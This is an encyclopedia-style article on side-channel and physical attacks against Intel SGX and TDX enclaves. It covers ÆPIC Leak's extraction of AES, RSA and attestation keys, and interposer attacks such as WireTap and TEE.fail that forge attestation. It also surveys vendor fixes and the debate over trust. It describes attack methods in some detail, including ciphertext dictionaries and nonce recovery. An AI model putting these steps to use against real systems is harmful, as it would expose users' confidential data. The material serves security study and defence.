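ÆPIC Leak used this method to attack a 128-bit AES key in an enclave that used Intel's own cryptographic library. The library's AES code runs in constant time, which protects it against side channels such as page faults but not against an attacker who can read the key directly. One register exposed 96 bits of the key. The other 32 could be read at a different point in the program or found by brute force in at most 10.7 seconds. The attack recovered 94 of 100 random keys in an average of 1.35 seconds each.

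RSA keys were harder to extract. The researchers captured the secret values as they passed through registers during the library's key setup, and any one of four values was enough to reconstruct a 1024-bit private key. The attack succeeded in 72 of 100 attempts and took 82 seconds on average. Single-stepping missed the right instruction in 18 of the failures, and the other 10 returned data from unrelated programs. An attacker can usually restart the enclave and try again, so these failures mostly delay the attack.

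Intel's standard sealing functions use the sealing key for AES encryption, so the key leaked through the same AES weakness. In a test enclave, the researchers recovered the key during this step and decrypted the data the enclave had sealed.

Borrello and colleagues then attacked the quoting enclave, which Intel supplies to sign attestation statements. Its private key for EPID, one of Intel's attestation schemes, is stored outside the enclave, encrypted with a sealing key. They modified the untrusted service that passes the encrypted key to the enclave, leaked the sealing key while the enclave was using it, and decrypted the EPID key. The decryption passed an integrity check that would have failed with a wrong sealing key.

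### How one stolen attestation key harms other users

A leaked attestation key does wider damage than a leaked AES key, which exposes the data of one enclave, because it undermines the evidence that every remote user relies on. Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an enclave in the cloud. An attacker extracts an attestation key from one vulnerable machine, writes an ordinary program that imitates the enclave, and uses the key to sign a statement containing the hash of the genuine enclave's code. The hospital's software verifies the signature, finds the expected hash and sends the records to the imitation, whose memory the attacker can read.

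The attack can work even if the server the hospital meant to use is fully patched and the attacker has never touched it. The attacker still has to redirect the hospital's connection to the fake enclave, which is easy for a dishonest cloud provider and harder for an outsider. Borrello and colleagues conclude that nobody could trust SGX on any platform until Intel replaced the keys. They add that the theft might also affect TDX, Intel's protection for whole virtual machines, because its attestation depends on SGX.

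### Who could use the bug

Reading the APIC's addresses requires root or administrator access. On a machine without enclaves, someone with that access can already read other programs' memory, so the bug matters mainly for SGX.

Guest virtual machines cannot use ÆPIC Leak against one another. None of the hypervisors the researchers analysed gives guests access to the physical APIC, and Intel's hardware-virtualized version of the APIC did not leak. A malicious hypervisor can use the bug, but SGX's threat model already includes that attacker.

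The researchers tested 31 Intel and AMD processors and found that four leaked: two Ice Lake laptop chips, an Alder Lake desktop chip and an Ice Lake server chip. They class all four as based on Intel's Sunny Cove core design. Their website lists most 10th-, 11th- and 12th-generation Intel processors as vulnerable, but the 11th-generation Tiger Lake chip they tested was not. The server chip mattered most in practice because Intel had already deprecated SGX on the affected client generations.

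### The researchers' advice and Intel's fix

Borrello and colleagues reported the bug to Intel in December 2021. They concluded that the only short-term protections were to disable the APIC's memory-mapped interface or to stop relying on SGX. Switching the APIC to its newer mode, x2APIC, disables that interface because x2APIC uses special processor registers instead of memory addresses. In their tests, the switch stopped the leak completely with no loss of speed. But a hostile operating system could switch back, so they proposed that microcode should enforce x2APIC mode or that attestation should report which mode is in use.

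"ÆPIC Leak" found the alternative mitigations slower or incomplete. Keeping enclave memory out of the caches would stop the leak but severely slow every enclave. Flushing all caches at each enclave exit took about 320,000 cycles, and it works only with hyperthreading disabled, since a second thread can otherwise read data while the enclave is running. Programmers could store secrets only in the 4 bytes of each block that the APIC overwrites, but an interrupt might still expose them when the processor saves the registers.

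Intel published its advisory for the bug, CVE-2022-21233, on 9 August 2022. It released updates to the microcode and to its SDK for writing enclaves, and planned a TCB recovery. It rated the severity as medium, at 6.0 out of 10, based on a serious loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with an attack that lets someone forge attestation statements.

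According to *Pandora* (Alder, Daniel and colleagues, 2023), the microcode clears internal buffers when an enclave exits, so stale data can still be in them while the enclave is running. Enclaves routinely read input from ordinary memory at addresses supplied by untrusted software, and the operating system can make such an address point to the APIC. The enclave would then read stale secrets, treat them as input and might pass them on. Intel therefore tells developers to restrict the alignment and size of such reads. In the original experiments, reads of eight bytes or more returned all ones.

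The SDK update applies this rule to the code that copies data into enclaves. According to Intel's SDK release notes (Intel, 2025), version 2.17.1 changed the standard memory-copying functions, which made them slower, and version 2.18 recovered some of the speed. Intel left one library, which handles calls without leaving the enclave, unprotected until 2.18 because it considered the security benefit too small to justify the likely slowdown.

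Alder and colleagues checked how well enclave software followed the new rules, which also cover related flaws that Intel (2022) had disclosed in June. Using an automated tool, they found no protection in three of the 11 software frameworks they examined, including the commercial products SCONE and EnclaveOS. The tool also flagged 22 places in version 2.19 of Intel's own SDK where startup code lacked a check. They did not demonstrate any theft through these gaps, but the results show that much of the fix depends on each developer.

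Newer machines can lock the APIC in x2APIC mode, which is closer to what the researchers wanted. Sneddon (2022), an Intel engineer, added Linux support for this lock in *x86/apic*. On platforms with this feature, the BIOS sets the lock whenever SGX or TDX is enabled, and the operating system cannot undo it. An owner who needs the old mode has to turn off both SGX and TDX.

Intel has since disclosed hardware flaws that affect SGX and allow privilege escalation. CIRCL's *CVE-2022-41804* (2023) describes one in some Xeon processors that lets a privileged user inject errors and gain further privileges. MiTAC Computing's *Intel® Xeon® 6 Processor Firmware Advisory, Aug. 18, 2025* (2025) lists two more in Xeon 6 processors that use SGX or TDX, which Intel addressed with microcode updates.

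## Intel's withdrawal of SGX from client processors and the dispute over trust

By August 2022, when Borrello and colleagues published ÆPIC Leak, Intel had dropped SGX from its new laptop and desktop processors. It kept SGX in its Xeon server processors, but with weaker memory encryption. In October 2025, researchers exploited that encryption with cheap home-made hardware and revived the dispute over whom SGX protects against.

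### The end of SGX on laptops and desktops

Intel's (2022) datasheet for 11th-generation desktop Core processors lists SGX among four "Deprecated Technologies". The press reported the change in January 2022, after Intel released a datasheet for its newest processors. *SGX deprecation impacts DRM and Ultra HD Blu-ray support* (2022) reported that both the 11th and 12th generations lacked SGX, and Borrello and colleagues date Intel's announcement to the same month. The 10th generation was therefore the last client line with SGX.

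Accounts of why Intel withdrew SGX are second-hand. HardenedVault's *Intel SGX deprecation review* (2022) says the official explanation was "market reasons", while Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, writes that performance was one reason. Neither cites attacks as a reason. ÆPIC Leak, at least, cannot explain the first removal, because Intel learned of that bug in December 2021, when 11th-generation processors were already on sale.

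Intel seems to have left SGX out of the 11th-generation desktop Core chips as a product decision, not because of the chip design. Intel's *Software Security Guidance* lists these chips under the same processor identifier as the Xeon E-2300, a family of small-server chips, and marks that identifier for an SGX update in May 2025.

The most visible loss was Ultra HD Blu-ray playback. The copy protection on these discs ran inside an SGX enclave. According to a Chaos Computer Club conference page, playing a legally bought disc on a PC required CyberLink's PowerDVD software, Windows 10 and a 7th- to 10th-generation Intel processor with SGX. Anyone who replaced such a PC with a newer Intel model could not play the discs on the new one.

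### SGX on servers, beside TDX

A customer asked on Intel's forum whether the company would drop SGX altogether. Intel's support staff declined to discuss future products but said that server processors "continue to support SGX". As of 2026, SGX is still available on third- to fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors, Xeon 6 and some smaller Xeon models. In a technical paper from April, Intel (2026) treats SGX and TDX as parallel technologies for confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it.

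TDX protects a whole virtual machine instead of part of a program, so customers can move existing software into it with little change. An Intel module runs in a special processor mode beside the hypervisor and controls entry to each protected machine. The disadvantage is a larger TCB, since a flaw in the guest's operating system can expose everything in the virtual machine.

TDX has not entirely replaced SGX. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how an SGX enclave still signs TDX's attestation statements. Intel has discontinued its attestation service for EPID, the scheme whose key ÆPIC Leak extracted. SGX now supports only a newer scheme that lets customers run their own attestation services.

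### SGX.Fail and the problem of slow updates

TCB recovery protects users only if operators install the patches and users reject machines that lack them. To find out how well this works, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues surveyed the known attacks on SGX in *SoK* and examined two deployed systems, PowerDVD and the Secret Network blockchain, which uses enclaves to run contracts on private data. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the project's SGX.Fail website, reports that both fell short of the security their vendors intended.

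Secret Network keeps one master key in the enclaves of all its validators, the machines that run the network, so a single vulnerable machine can expose everyone's data. PowerDVD has a different problem because it runs on its customers' own PCs, and a customer who wants to copy discs has little reason to install a patch. The vendor must either lock out paying customers with unpatched PCs or accept machines whose keys an attacker may have stolen.

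Updates are also frequent. Intel's guidance lists TCB recoveries in February 2024, autumn 2024 and May 2025, by which time Intel had counted 19 in total. Some require a new BIOS, which operators usually get from the machine's manufacturer. Even operators who patch at once have no protection until a patch exists. Intel published its advisory on ÆPIC Leak eight months after the researchers reported it.

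### Why servers got weaker memory encryption

On client processors, SGX's memory encryption used a value that changed with every write, so writing the same data twice produced two different ciphertexts. The processor also kept a tree of counters, with its root stored on the chip. If someone replaced part of the memory with an older copy, the counters no longer matched and the processor detected the replacement.

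Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025, first published by Intel in March 2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* why Intel stopped using the integrity tree on large servers. Developers had begun to put whole applications into enclaves, as Haven did, and these needed far more protected memory than the small security programs Intel had expected. Each additional level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight, but the processor must fetch the levels from memory to check the data, which takes bandwidth, and the tree itself takes up space. Dropping the tree helped Intel raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

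The replacement encrypts memory with AES-XTS, a standard method in which the result depends only on the key, the data and the address. Suppose an enclave twice stores the answer "yes" in the same place. With made-up ciphertexts, someone watching the wires between processor and memory sees this:

```
First write:   address 0x4000, data "yes"  ->  ciphertext 9c41...
Second write:  address 0x4000, data "yes"  ->  ciphertext 9c41...
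```

The observer sees only the ciphertexts but can tell that the answer has not changed. An observer who also knows from the program's source code that the first write always stores "yes" can read 9c41 at that address as "yes" until the key changes. Under the old scheme, the second ciphertext would have differed from the first.

Intel's 2026 paper describes the weakness similarly. An attacker can build a separate dictionary for each 16-byte block of a cache line. Values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, are the easiest to recover.

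Johnson and colleagues replaced the integrity tree's protection against hostile software with other checks. An extra bit stored with each cache line records whether an enclave wrote that line. Ordinary software that reads an enclave's line gets a fixed value, and if an enclave reads a line of its own that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor disables SGX. At start-up, firmware also checks that no two protected addresses map to the same physical location.

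Their own comparison shows that the new scheme protects neither integrity nor freshness (the guarantee that memory holds the latest data, not an old copy) against physical attacks. It marks confidentiality as protected, with a footnote limiting this to attackers who see the ciphertext only once. Intel's 2026 paper changes that entry to "Partial". The paper also describes an optional mode that stores a short authentication code with each line. The code detects altered data but not an old line replayed together with its old code.

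### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

The three attacks of October 2025 all use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven announced the first, Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham for less than 50 euros. Their interposer works with DDR4 memory and behaves normally at start-up, so it passes the firmware's check. Later the attacker flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory in SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

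Replay is especially serious on SGX because all enclaves on a machine share one memory key. If an attacker copied a victim's ciphertext and restored it to the same address after the attacker's enclave had taken over that page, it would decrypt correctly for the attacker.

WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses an interposer that reads data without altering it. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the interposer costs less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics and can extract an SGX attestation key. As with the key that ÆPIC Leak obtained, the stolen key can be used to harm people who have never used the tampered machine.

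Both attacks applied to third-generation Xeon processors. A few weeks later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap to newer servers with DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail*. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated logic analysers, which record electrical signals.

On a server with fifth-generation Xeon processors, the researchers attacked the enclave that certifies the machine's attestation keys. This enclave's provisioning certification key supports the attestation of both SGX and TDX. The interposer could monitor only one of the machine's memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the relevant pages on that channel. They flushed the processor's caches to make the data cross the memory bus, and paused the enclave at the right moments with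 a controlled-channel attack, the method Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2015.

As in the attack on Libgcrypt, the researchers targeted k, the secret one-time number behind a signature, because knowing it reveals the signing key. The enclave first fills a table with multiples of a known point on an elliptic curve, then looks up an entry for each group of a few bits of k. The researchers built a dictionary of the ciphertexts that the entries produce, saw which ciphertext appeared at each step, and recovered k from a single signature. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the encrypted values themselves reveal the secret.

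Intel's attestation rated the machine as fully up to date. The researchers used the stolen key to certify their own attestation keys and sign statements for software that ran with no protection. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX, could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. They attacked Secret Network without a forged statement, by reading one machine's private key directly from its enclave and using it to obtain the network's master key.

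They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a server with one of AMD's latest processors. Those processors hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from someone with a probe on the memory bus.

The attack also affects confidential AI computing on Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), in which a protected virtual machine works with a GPU that supplies its own attestation, so that users can check that the server's owner cannot read their data. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. Two applications, one hosting Jupyter notebooks and the other an interface to a language model, passed the check while running without any protection. Both relied on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software under TDX. The researchers did not break the GPU's own protection, and the Nvidia attestation was genuine.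 But because the TDX statement was forged, the user could not reliably tell that the Nvidia attestation came from another machine.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires both physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. These requirements stop most outsiders, but a server's owner already meets both.

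### The vendors' replies

In *TEE.fail*, a security announcement of 28 October 2025, Intel lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 as the affected platforms. It treats physical attacks like TEE.fail as out of scope, as it did with VoltPillager in 2020. AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

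A fix for current processors is unlikely. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, microcode cannot update the memory encryption engine. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust solution in new hardware. Programmers can protect particularly sensitive values by mixing in fresh random data at every write, as Intel's 2026 paper suggests, but this takes extra storage. Adding random data only once merely enlarges the attacker's dictionary.

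Intel has nevertheless offered customers a way to reduce the risk. Its Platform Ownership Endorsements let the owner of a server sign a certificate containing the machine's unique identifier. A remote user can then check who owns the machine as well as whether its processor is genuine.

### Whom the customer still has to trust

In ordinary cloud computing, a customer must trust the provider's administrators and hypervisor, and is exposed to anyone who breaks into either. The best argument for enclaves is that SGX and TDX are designed to exclude all of these. Entering a guarded building and fitting a circuit board to a particular server is much harder than stealing an administrator's password. Google, which reviewed TDX's security with Intel in 2023, called the technology a valuable addition to its cloud because it isolates customers' virtual machines from the hosting environment. Intel also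 points to TCB recovery as its way of repairing flaws. Its record on software attacks partly supports this, since it fixed Plundervolt and ÆPIC Leak, though not always quickly.

Critics reply that vendors and their customers promised more than this. Johnson and colleagues, all Intel employees, wrote that most hardware owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data". Their paper also shows that the new encryption cannot detect physical tampering with memory. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article from October 2025, accuses companies large and small of exaggerated promises and misconceptions about enclaves.

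Chuang and colleagues point out that many blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is, and use enclaves to avoid trusting its operator. These operators normally have physical access to their machines, so a threat model that excludes physical attacks leaves out the networks' main adversary. This criticism applies less to a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and worries mainly about hackers.

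Some deployers have kept enclaves and added further checks. *Mind the Gap*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, a company that works on Ethereum, argues that users need more than attestation and proposes a second proof, from the data centre's operator, that the machine is in a trusted facility. Sakurai's system adds a similar check, which takes a few milliseconds, using an ordinary digital certificate tied to the processor's identifier. The check would also expose an attacker who forges attestation statements with a key stolen from a processor elsewhere, because Intel's certificates bind each key to its processor. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors.

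These measures keep out machines run by unknown parties, but they require trust in the organisation that vouches for each machine. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to that organisation's servers. A customer who wanted protection from the cloud provider must therefore still rely on the provider's honesty and physical security.

Guarding the building does not stop attacks that need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes such an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which extracts the secret seed from which their attestation keys are derived. To limit what software can observe, *OTRO* proposes keeping the protected virtual machine but making the tokenizer's memory accesses independent of the user's prompt. This would remove the pattern TDXRay relies on, even if the host still watches every access.
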